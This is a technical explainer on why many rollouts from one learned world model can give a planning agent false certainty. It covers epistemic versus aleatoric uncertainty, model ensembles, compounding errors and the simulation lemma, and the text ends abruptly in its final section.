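# Why many rollouts from one world model give an agent false certainty

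## World models, rollouts and two kinds of uncertainty

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next from the current state of an environment and, where an agent acts in it, the agent's action. An agent is any program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as one that controls a robot, plays a game or operates a web browser. A world model lets the agent try an action in simulation before taking it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds. It also acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what a world model is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a definition broad enough to include video generators that predict the next frame with no action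 specified. Planning mostly relies on a narrower class, models that predict the consequences of actions, and from here on "world model" means a model of this kind.

These models have spread well beyond the games where many of them started. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, survey uses in robotics, autonomous driving, video prediction, scientific modelling, medical imaging, educational measurement and finance. The models are attractive mostly because acting in the real world can be slow or risky. Training a model, a single action in machine-learning engineering, can take days, and validating a scientific result can take months. An agent practising on somebody's live computer account might move their money. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues from such cases that agents should do most of their practice inside a learned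 model and act in the real world sparingly.

A rollout is one simulated future, which an agent makes by feeding a world model's predictions back into the model step by step. Rollouts take little compute, so an agent can run hundreds of them. But all the rollouts from one model share its mistakes, so running more of them gives a more precise estimate of what the model predicts without testing that prediction against the world. An agent that treats the spread of the outcomes (their standard deviation) as its whole uncertainty can therefore become very sure of something false.

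### How a rollout works

We can write the model as a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each possible next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. Developers fit this distribution to records of what happened, usually by adjusting a neural network until it gives the recorded transitions high probability. Many models also predict a reward, a numerical score for how well a step served the task.

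To make a rollout, the agent starts from a state s₀ and an action a₀ and draws s₁ at random from p(· | s₀, a₀). It then puts s₁ back in with the next action, draws s₂ from p(· | s₁, a₁), and goes on to some chosen horizon. The real environment enters this procedure once, through s₀, and every later input is the model's own output. Because each step is a random draw, a second rollout with the same start and the same actions can end somewhere else. (Some models return a single prediction instead of a distribution. Repeating a rollout in one of those gives the same future every time.)

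Many world models run their rollouts in a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation that a person would not recognise as a state. An encoder produces it from the history of observations, because a camera image holds hundreds of thousands of pixel values, most of them irrelevant to the task. Zhu warns against confusing the latent state with the true state of the environment, since the two need not correspond one to one. A model can predict latent states well without having captured anything about the world. For example, if an encoder maps every situation to the same constant, the next latent state is perfectly predictable, but the model is useless for any decision.

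### From rollouts to a decision

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to the far end of an office floor. It can take a short route through the kitchen or a longer one along the corridor. Its developers trained its world model on six months of logs from earlier trips. The robot's planner, the procedure that compares candidate actions by their simulated results and picks one, runs 200 rollouts of each route. The corridor route takes about 70 seconds in every rollout. The kitchen route takes 40 seconds in 184 rollouts, but in the other 16 somebody is standing at the fridge, so the robot waits and the trip takes 100 seconds. The kitchen route averages 44.8 seconds, so the planner picks it.

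With a different goal, the same rollouts can favour the other route. If the parcel is worthless after 90 seconds, the corridor is the better choice, because the kitchen route fails in 8 percent of the rollouts and the corridor route in none. An average alone would mislead the planner here. It needs the whole range of outcomes, so it matters whether that range is right.

Now suppose a cleaner waxed the kitchen floor last night, and the logs contain no waxed floors. The model learned from floors on which wheels grip, so the wheels grip in all 200 kitchen rollouts. Another 2,000 rollouts would make the 8 percent estimate more precise, but the wheels would grip in all of those too.

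### Three uses of rollouts

The robot's method, scoring whole sequences of actions, is the most direct use of a world model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard version called PETS. At every time step, the program proposes many action sequences, estimates the expected reward of each from rollouts, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction because each plan uses new observations. After the robot's wheels slip on the wax, the next plan starts from its actual position, though the model still doesn't account for the wax.

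A second use is to train a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, on simulated experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 work with first making this succeed at scale on raw images. In one of their tasks, based on the game Doom, a controller trained entirely inside a learned model worked in the real game with no further training. The Dreamer family of agents continues this line. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4 by training a world model on recorded Minecraft play, then teaching the same network to predict actions and rewards, and finally improving the policy by trial and error on rollouts alone. The agent obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training. But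 a single learned network generated all the futures in that last stage and the scores attached to them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a policy trained this way can keep the biases it picked up from the model, even if it never uses the model again after deployment.

The third use is tree search, in which the planner branches out from the current state over possible actions and uses the model's predictions to decide which branches to simulate more. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's MuZero, whose model predicts only what the search needs, such as rewards and the long-run value of a position, rather than what the board or screen will look like. According to Zidan and colleagues, training a policy does the computation in advance, while searching repeats it at every decision and can adapt better to unfamiliar states.

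Developers also use rollouts to test a finished policy before deploying it. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) covers world models both as evaluators and as training simulators. In Yang's notation, ρ is the true value of a policy, its expected reward in the real environment, and ρ̂ is its expected reward in the model, which is what the rollouts estimate. The difference is easy to forget when results are labeled only "expected reward".

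### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that would remain even if the model were right. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data or knowledge could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They could look up the word, which means head, but they couldn't look up how the coin will land. In the office, uncertainty about whether a person will be at the fridge is aleatoric, and uncertainty about what wheels do on wax is epistemic.

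The two kinds of uncertainty become hard to tell apart once an agent combines them into one probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The probability of heads is one half for the first coin, and averaging over the possible biases gives one half for the second too. A simulator that uses this probability generates flips the same way for both coins, so nobody could tell from its output which coin it was simulating.

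Something similar is true of a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. Chua and colleagues classify such a network as capturing aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. They also note that the variance can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data, a point they consider underappreciated. On the waxed floor, the variance might be large or small, and neither value would mean much. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires an additional method, most often comparing the predictions of several models.

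A third source is uncertainty about the starting state. Suppose the kitchen door is round a corner and the robot cannot see whether it is open. Even if doors are entirely predictable and the robot has an excellent model of them, it doesn't know which s₀ to start from. Wang and colleagues give a more dangerous hypothetical, in which a robot's internal state loses track of an obstacle that is out of view, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it, leaving no time to stop. This kind of uncertainty concerns the present situation rather than how situations change, and an agent handles it differently, though it could be classed as epistemic because a look round the corner would resolve it. In the usual formalism, the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revises it with each observation. The agent can then start different rollouts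 from different states in that distribution. Not every system makes full use of this. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) notes that Dreamer learns a full distribution over latent states but samples only one to start an imagined trajectory.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the model can observe and represent. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even the coin flip, the textbook case of chance, becomes partly a matter of ignorance once somebody could measure the coin's physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model, which tracks more hidden variables, can resolve structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. If the robot had access to the office calendar, the crowd at the fridge may turn out to follow the end of the Tuesday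 meeting, in which case some of that 8 percent was not chance. But more inputs also mean more to fit, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that such a change generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty while raising epistemic uncertainty until more data arrive.

Epistemic uncertainty is commonly called reducible, and Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) follow this usage in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* when they write that it vanishes in the limit of infinite data. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this fails if the extra data are more of the same. In the counterexample, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and observations can be collected in two places. Observations at the first place are coin flips unrelated to the bit, while the observation at the second equals the bit. All the training data come from the first place,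 but the agent has to predict what it will find at the second. A million more observations from the first place leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, and one observation from the second removes it.

The example is extreme, because the training data never include the second place. Young also treats the case where a small fraction of the data comes from there. More data of the same kind are then eventually enough, but the amount needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. The robot's logs are like the first case, since they contain no trips across wax. The robot could learn a good deal about wax from a single trip across it, but nothing from any number of trips across dry floors. So epistemic uncertainty is reducible in the sense that some data would reduce it, but the agent may not be collecting those data.

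### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Meteorologists and machine-learning researchers mean different things by a member of an ensemble. In meteorology, a member is one forecast run, or rollout, and all the members may come from the same model with slightly different starting states. In machine learning, a member is one trained model. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the usual method, in which each network trains on its own resampled version of the data and predicts the next state separately. A "fifty-member ensemble" could therefore be fifty rollouts from one model or a set of fifty models, and only the second allows a comparison between models.

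This report uses "forecast ensemble" in the meteorologist's sense, for a set of rollouts from one model or several, and "model ensemble" for a set of separately trained or separately built models. "Spread" refers to differences among rollouts, and "disagreement" to differences between the predictions of the models in a model ensemble. The robot's 200 trips through the kitchen form a forecast ensemble with a spread of about 16 seconds, but there is no disagreement to measure because they all come from one model. PETS plans with a model ensemble, and Chua and colleagues found that five networks were enough for all their experiments.

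## What more rollouts measure and what they cannot

Suppose the delivery robot now works outdoors, and someone steps into the road ahead of it. It has to stop within 11 m. In its world model, stopping distances are normally distributed with a mean of 8 m and a standard deviation of 1 m. The limit is three standard deviations above the mean, so the collision risk in the model is 0.135 percent, or about one stop in 740.

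A planner would estimate that risk by running rollouts and counting collisions. A hundred rollouts will most likely contain none. Ten thousand will contain about 14, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.23 percent, and a million would narrow the interval to about 0.128 to 0.142 percent. The mean stopping distance is easier to estimate, since 10,000 rollouts are enough to get within 2 cm.

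These intervals measure sampling error, which comes from running finitely many rollouts and shrinks with the square root of their number. More rollouts do not change model error, the gap between the model's predictions and what happens in the world.

### The variance that one model leaves out

Many different models could fit the same training data about equally well. Write D for the data, θ for one complete setting of a model's parameters, and Y for the outcome, here the stopping distance. If we average over all the settings that the data leave plausible, weighting each by its probability, the variance of Y splits into two terms:

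Var(Y | D) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The law of total variance splits the variance of a prediction into two terms. The first, the within-model variance, is how much the rollouts of one model differ from each other, averaged over the plausible models. The second, the between-model variance, is how much the models' mean predictions differ.

To prove this, let m(θ) be the mean outcome under model θ. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so E[Y² | θ] = Var(Y | θ) + m(θ)². Averaging over θ gives E[Y²] = E[Var(Y | θ)] + E[m(θ)²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, E[m(θ)]², from both sides leaves the total variance on the left. The right side is then the within-model term plus E[m(θ)²] − E[m(θ)]², which is the variance of m(θ).

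Training normally produces a single setting, θ̂. As the planner adds rollouts, their sample variance converges to Var(Y | θ̂), which is 1 m² for the robot and is one of the values averaged in the first term. The rollouts provide no estimate of the second term, because estimating the variance between models requires at least two models.

Now suppose the developers train five models that fit the data equally well. Their mean stopping distances are 5.5, 7, 8, 9.2 and 10.8 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The within-model term is still 1 m², but the between-model term is 3.3 m², so the total standard deviation is about 2.1 m. If the planner again runs 10,000 rollouts, 2,000 on each model, it will count about 916 collisions. The estimated risk is then 9.2 percent, nearly 70 times the first estimate.

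The 9.2 percent estimate is much less solid than it looks from the number of rollouts. About 841 of the 916 collisions come from the model with a mean of 10.8 m, and without that model the estimate would drop below 1 percent. Five models are a small sample of the plausible ones, and more rollouts from each don't make that sample bigger.

The problem is worse if all five models learned on dry road and the road is now wet. If the true mean on the wet road is 12 m, still with a standard deviation of 1 m, the true collision risk is 84 percent. The law of total variance is an identity, so it still holds, but it describes variance only over the models in the average, and none of these five represents the wet road.

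*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applied the split to neural networks, treating the within-model term as aleatoric uncertainty and the between-model term as epistemic. In one test, the training points clustered in three places and the noise varied from place to place. Total uncertainty, the sum of the two terms, did not identify the regions with little data, but the epistemic part, measured there with entropy instead of variance, was highest where data were scarce. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) uses the same decomposition but avoids this problem by assuming constant noise in its experiments, so any change in variance from one input to another must come from the between-model term.

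A planner with several models needs to keep track of which model produced each rollout. In one version of PETS, the planning method from the previous section, each rollout stays with one model from start to finish. Chua and colleagues compute the aleatoric part as the average variance among rollouts of the same model, and the epistemic part as the variance of the models' averages. They used 20 rollouts and five models, so each average came from only four rollouts and was noisy. This noise adds a quarter of the within-model variance to the between-model variance unless the planner subtracts it.

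Engineers who simulate queues and factories have worked on the same problem since at least the 1990s. *Uncertainty Quantification using Simulation Output* (2023) distinguishes the effect of too few simulation runs from the effect of too little real-world data behind the simulation's inputs. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, warn that ignoring the lack of data "may lead to unfounded confidence". Their test case is a network of four service stations, with arrival times, service times and routing estimated from records. The true network is stable and holds about 12.7 customers on average. Starting with 50 observations of each input, they resampled the data to find other plausible parameter values. On average, 44 percent of the resampled settings produced a network whose queues grow forever. With 500 observations the share was 2.3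 percent, and with 5,000 it was zero. An analyst who fitted the inputs once and got a stable network could run any number of simulations of it without discovering this uncertainty.

Xie and her colleagues use the split to recommend collecting more real data if the input term dominates the total variance, and running more simulations if the simulation term does. Their method assumes that the simulation has the right structure and only its parameters are uncertain, so it would not cover the wet road either.

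### The error floor

The same reasoning shows how far the average of many rollouts is likely to be from the truth. Write the outcome of one rollout from model m as

Y = μ + b + e

where μ is the true mean outcome, b is model m's error in this situation, and e is the random part of that rollout. Suppose that b averages zero over the situations the planner meets and has variance τ², that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, and that e has variance σ² and is independent from one rollout to the next. The planner runs N rollouts, split evenly among M models, and averages them all.

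The random parts contribute σ²/N. The average of the M model errors has a variance made of M variances and M(M−1) covariances, divided by M², or (Mτ² + M(M−1)ρτ²)/M². Simplifying and adding the two parts gives

expected squared error = σ²/N + τ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/M)

N appears only in the first term. As the planner adds rollouts, the error falls towards the second term and never gets below it.

If σ = 1 and τ = 2 (about how far apart the five stopping models were), the floor is 4 with one model, 0.8 with five models whose errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 2.4 with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table gives square roots, so that the errors are in metres.

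| Rollouts N | Standard error σ/√N | Actual error, one model | Actual error, five models, ρ = 0 | Actual error, five models, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.02 | 0.95 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 1.55 |

A planner that reports the standard error as its margin of error understates its actual error by a factor of about 6 at 10 rollouts and 200 at 10,000. The factor grows because extra rollouts shrink the standard error but barely change the actual error.

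The assumption that model errors average to zero is optimistic. If a model errs in the same direction in most situations, the square of that overall bias adds to the floor.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested the one-model case on a large scale, though with language models rather than world models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, they gave 15 models 529 questions that can only be answered by rough estimation, and collected 2.51 million answers. They split each error into a part shared by all of one model's answers to a question and a part specific to the single answer. The shared part made up a median of 90.6 percent of the error variance, so averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

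Two of their other results show that the spread of these models' answers was not a guide to how wrong they were. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, changed the error of the average answer by at most about 1 percent. Letting copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own shrank the differences between answers by 93 percent but left their common error unchanged. These results come from quiz questions rather than simulated futures, but the algebra requires only repeated draws from one model.

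### What a set of models is worth

The floor can be written as τ² divided by an effective number of models,

M / (1 + (M−1)ρ)

which is how many models with unrelated errors would do as well as the M models at hand. Five models with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.67. A hundred are worth 1.98. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of language models that grade other models' work, the number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no panel of any size is worth more than two independent members. The idea is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as some smaller number of independent ones.

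Correlated errors can limit the gain from combining forecasts of infectious disease. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining models improved accuracy by 34 percent, compared with the 97 percent that unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have achieved. One of the 20 clusters formed from its 58 models held 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. If ρ is 0.86, those 14 models are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones. Mixing different language models helped somewhat in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study. Single answers from different models had errors with a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.1 for 30 answers from the same model.

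One reason not to rely too heavily on the formula is that it gives the average squared error, which can hide how often every model is wrong at once. For a robot, how often every model misses the same collision matters more than the average error. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail together. On a mathematics benchmark, all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small count, but the 95 percent interval starts at 3.0 percent, still above the prediction.

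The formula also assumes that the models are equally good. With ρ = 0.5, replacing one model with five lowers the floor only if the five have a typical error below about 2.6 m, against 2 m for the original. Higgins, Du and Smith (2018), in *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, tested four imperfect models of a simple chaotic equation from population biology. Combining them usually, but not always, beat the best single model. But the combination also used more runs, and they argue that a large set of runs from the best model may well do better given equal computing power. So if one model is much better than the rest and the planner has run it only a few times, running it more can be the right choice.

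### The case that one model can be calibrated

The argument so far has assumed that the model's spread covers only the randomness of the road. A good objection is that training doesn't separate that randomness from the neural network's own mistakes. One noise term covers both, and training will widen it if the network's predictions keep missing.

Developers usually train such networks with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The most common one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. For a normal forecast with mean m and variance v, this penalty is

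½ log v + (y − m)² / 2v

plus a constant. Average it over many examples and set the derivative with respect to v to zero, and the best v turns out to be the average of (y − m)², the forecast's mean squared error. That includes both the randomness σ² and the model error τ². With σ = 1 and τ = 2, the best variance is 5, and the model's rollouts will have a standard deviation of 2.24 m instead of 1 m.

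In the stopping problem, a mean of 8 m and a standard deviation of 2.24 m give a 9.0 percent chance of exceeding 11 m, almost the same as the result from the five models. The mean is still typically 2 m off, and a planner that treats σ/√N as its margin of error is still badly wrong. But the collision risk depends on the whole distribution, and the distribution from the one model is reasonable.

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 10 percent probability happen 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Proper scoring does not guarantee calibration. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example in which logistic regression, a simple method, minimises a proper penalty but is badly miscalibrated, although answering 50 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated. They prove that,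 for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its output probabilities would lower the penalty by much. A large network can usually learn such adjustments during training, so it plausibly meets this condition. However, the penalty has to be low on new data. A network that has memorised a small training set makes almost no errors on that set, so its noise term has almost no error to account for.

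If training leaves a model miscalibrated, developers can correct it afterwards. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) hold back some of the data, check how often outcomes fall below each predicted percentile, and fit a function that maps predicted percentages to observed ones. They tested this on ordering perishable goods, using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Their planner scored 5,000 random order sequences with 300 samples each. With the corrected demand model, waste and unmet demand together fell from 20,506 units to 16,793. The problem suits the method well because the planner's orders didn't affect demand in the test, so no plan could lead the demand model into situations its data didn't cover.

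Malik and colleagues also prove that if a world model is calibrated for a policy, the policy's average value in the model equals its average value in the real environment. Model error then does not affect this average, which many planners estimate.

Chua and colleagues' results also give the objection some support. They ranked types of model by how well the resulting agent performed. Ensembles of probabilistic networks came first, and a single probabilistic network came second, ahead of an ensemble of networks without noise terms, so on those tasks having a noise term helped more than having several models.

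### Unfamiliar states, new actions and lasting errors

Calibration is a property of averages, so a calibrated model can still be nearly useless. For example, a world model could ignore the current state and the action, and draw every next state according to how often the robot visits that state in the long run. This model is calibrated for the robot's current policy, so by Malik and colleagues' theorem it gives the policy's average value exactly right. But it makes the same predictions whether the robot brakes or accelerates. Malik and colleagues recognise this, and say a good model must also be sharp, with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

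The same averaging can hide a dangerous case even when the data includes it. Suppose 5 percent of the robot's recorded stops were on wet road, but the model has no input for wetness. A calibrated model would put the collision risk at about 4.3 percent for every stop. That is correct on average over a year of mixed weather, but the risk is 84 percent on a rainy day and 0.135 percent on a dry one.

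If the records contain no wet roads, even the average is wrong, because the noise term is no more reliable there than it was on the waxed floor. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which aims to train robots without any safety violations, describes obtaining a model with guaranteed calibration when conditions change as a "challenging open question". Its method uses a model ensemble as a heuristic instead.

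New actions cause the same trouble, and a planner is there to find new actions. The theorem requires calibration on the states and actions that the policy under evaluation produces, but the logs come from whatever policy was running before. If an operator always braked early and gently, the noise term fits gentle stops. A planner that considers driving faster and braking hard is asking about stops that nobody recorded. Malik and colleagues deal with this by repeating the whole cycle: run the agent, add the new data, retrain and recalibrate. That can work, but it means trying the hard stops on a real road before the model's risk estimates for them can be trusted. (Some errors do no harm. As Malik and colleagues point out, a model with wrong values can still put the actions in the right order. If it understates every stopping distance by 2 m, the shortest is still the shortest, though the planner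 may be wrong about whether it is under 11 m.)

The noise term also fails when an error persists, even on familiar data. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. One is that each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of heads. The other is that the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that this is heads. Both beliefs give the same probabilities for a single toss, like the two coins in the previous section. But the chance of ten tails in a row is about 1 in 59,000 under the first belief and 1 in 3 under the second.

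A noise term treats model error as independent from one stop to the next, but real model error often repeats. If the model overestimates the grip of the robot's tyres, it will overestimate it again at the next stop. Suppose the planner needs to estimate the average stopping distance over ten stops on the same road. Rollouts from the calibrated model draw fresh noise each time, so the average over ten has a standard deviation of 2.24/√10, or 0.7 m. If the model error is the same at all ten stops, the correct figure is √(4 + 1/10), or 2.0 m. A model with the right spread for one stop therefore gives a spread nearly three times too narrow for the average of ten. Errors can also repeat within a single long rollout, where they can grow from step to step.

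This can change which action is best. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. One type will almost certainly like the first film and dislike the second, and the other type will almost certainly do the reverse, so each film has a 50 percent chance of being liked. The other two films have a 62 percent chance each. They look better when judged one at a time, but there is a more than 10 percent chance that the user likes neither. With the first pair, the user will almost certainly like one. Comparing the pairs correctly requires a joint prediction, one that covers several outcomes together. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for such predictions, found that methods with similar scores on single outcomes differed clearly on sets of ten.

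Having several models does not solve this by itself, because the planner can still lose the persistence of each model's errors. In a second version of PETS, each rollout picks a model at random at every step, so the errors of different models partly cancel. Keeping one model for the whole rollout avoids this. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the choice made little difference to performance, much less than the type of model did. But those were short simulated control tasks, and the agent retrained its models after every trial on data from its own actions, so a lasting error had little time to affect performance.

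## How errors build up along a rollout

Most plans need many predictions in a row, unlike the stopping problem, which needed one. Over a long rollout, the model's error can grow faster than the spread among its rollouts.

Suppose the delivery robot drives straight down a corridor without steering. At each step its wheels push it sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ = 1 cm, and its world model predicts this correctly. But the model also wrongly moves the robot b = 0.5 cm to the left at every step. The random pushes are independent, so their variances add. After H steps the variance is Hσ², and the spread of the rollouts is σ√H. The model's error is the same at every step, so it adds up to bH.

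| Steps H | Spread σ√H | Model's drift bH | Real trips ending within two spreads of the model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 0.5 cm | 93% |
| 4 | 2 cm | 2 cm | 84% |
| 25 | 5 cm | 12.5 cm | 31% |
| 100 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 0.1% |

Drift and spread are equal when H = (σ/b)², which is 4 steps here. An interval of two spreads either side of the average should contain about 95 percent of real trips. It contains 93 percent at one step but only 31 percent at 25 steps, so a developer who checked only single steps would find little wrong. *SJEPA* (2026), which proposes a latent world model, recommends checking calibration separately for one-step and multi-step predictions for a similar reason.

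Training would remove a uniform drift, because a constant correction would lower the penalty. The remaining drifts are local. For example, the model might err left on carpet and right on tiles, with the errors averaging to zero over the logs. A well-trained noise term would account for some of this, as in the previous section, but it would only raise the noise per step from 1 to 1.12 cm. After 25 steps on carpet, the spread would be 5.6 cm, still less than half the drift.

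A more accurate model postpones the problem. If b were 0.1 cm, drift would not catch up with spread until step 100.

### Systems that amplify or damp errors

Linear growth assumes that an existing error neither grows nor shrinks by itself. But a robot that steers back towards the centre line removes part of any deviation, and a robot balancing a pole turns a small tilt into a larger one. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by L. The drift after H steps is then

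b(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

and the random pushes grow or shrink by the same factor. With L = 0.9, the drift levels off at 5 cm and the spread at 2.3 cm. With L = 1.1, they reach 49 cm and 24 cm after 25 steps and keep growing exponentially. In both cases the drift settles at a little over twice the spread. With L = 0.5 it never overtakes the spread at all. So the absolute error is worst in systems that amplify deviations, but in this simple model the ratio of drift to spread grows without limit only when L is exactly 1.

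*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general bound that grows exponentially in the same way when L is above 1. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) compared systems, datasets and training methods, and found that the system's dynamics had the largest effect on the shape and size of the error.

But the learned model has its own L, which may differ from the system's. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured L for models of a four-legged robot, using recordings of simulated walking at 50 time steps per second. The gap between two nearly identical rollouts doubled about every 1.1 seconds in models trained to predict one step ahead, but halved about every 1.6 seconds in models trained on eight steps of their own predictions. The one-step models had 14 percent less error at one step, but 2.6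 times as much at 100 steps and 5.4 times as much at 368. One-step training always starts from a recorded state, so the network is never trained to correct its own errors. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had derived an error bound suggesting that a model's ability to correct itself is a better guide than one-step error to how well an agent will perform with it.

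Damping shrinks the differences between rollouts along with the errors, so a narrow spread may come from the training method rather than the robot.

Singh also tested the uncertainty estimate of a published model for this robot. The model has five output heads on one shared network, and its uncertainty estimate is how much the heads disagree. Singh had to multiply that disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps before it covered 68 percent of outcomes, as one standard deviation should.

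Part of the growth comes from how the code runs its rollouts. After every step it averages the five heads' predictions, and all five continue from that average. The disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects only one step of divergence, even though the error has built up over all 100. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, and the share of outcomes within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Singh also tested sets of three separately trained models, which reached 48 percent on recordings they had not trained on, still not enough.

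Each head also predicts its own noise, and at one step this was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error. The previous section's argument that a noise term will absorb model error holds only with a proper scoring rule, which this code doesn't use. The code draws a random prediction and penalises its squared error. For a predicted mean μ, a predicted standard deviation σ and an outcome y, the expected penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 however wrong the mean is. These results concern one robot with one gait on flat ground, so the exact factors probably don't carry over to other systems, but this loss function would make the predicted noise collapse in any of them.

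### The simulation lemma

Theorists have a general bound on how far a model's errors can distort a plan's value. They add up the expected rewards, multiplying the one at step t by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them correctly. Suppose also that, in every state, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The simulation lemma then states that the policy's value in the model differs from its value in the real environment by at most

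γε / (1 − γ)²

The bound follows from running the model and the world side by side from the same state, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. At each step they diverge with a probability of at most ε, so the probability that they have diverged after t steps is at most tε. Their rewards are equal until they diverge and differ by at most 1 afterwards, so their expected rewards at step t differ by at most tε. Multiplying this by γᵗ and summing over all t gives the bound.

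With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a model that misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and says this is why some methods limit rollouts to fewer than about ten steps.

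The bound is looser than it has to be, because tε passes 1 after 100 steps and a probability can't. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) caps it at 1 in a version for a fixed number of steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the probability that model and world are still together, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. When the model has the rewards right, their bound is

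1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 50 in the example. They prove that no smaller bound is possible by constructing a case with two states that reaches it.

Rollouts from a single model can agree perfectly and still be far from the true value. Suppose a working robot earns 1 at every step, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The real robot has a 1 percent chance of breaking down at each step, after which it earns nothing, but the model leaves breakdowns out. Every rollout then returns 100, with zero spread, while the real robot's expected return is about 50.

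The actual error can be much smaller than the worst-case bound, which has to cover the case where every mistake changes the value as much as possible and is never undone. If somebody repairs the robot after one step, the model still misplaces 1 percent of the probability, but the true value is about 99, so the model's estimate is off by about 1 instead of 50. If the model confuses two states that lead to the same rewards, its estimate isn't off at all.

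Total variation is also a harsh measure for physical systems. A deterministic model that puts the robot 1 mm from its true position at every step could be excellent for planning, but it has ε = 1, the worst possible score, because it gives probability 1 to a state that never occurs.

The lemma is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires ε to hold in every state and developers can measure one-step error only in states they have recorded.

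### Leaving the training data

*SkyJEPA* (2026) describes how errors build up in a model that controls quadrotor drones. After the first step of a rollout, the model predicts from states that its earlier errors have shifted away from the true path.

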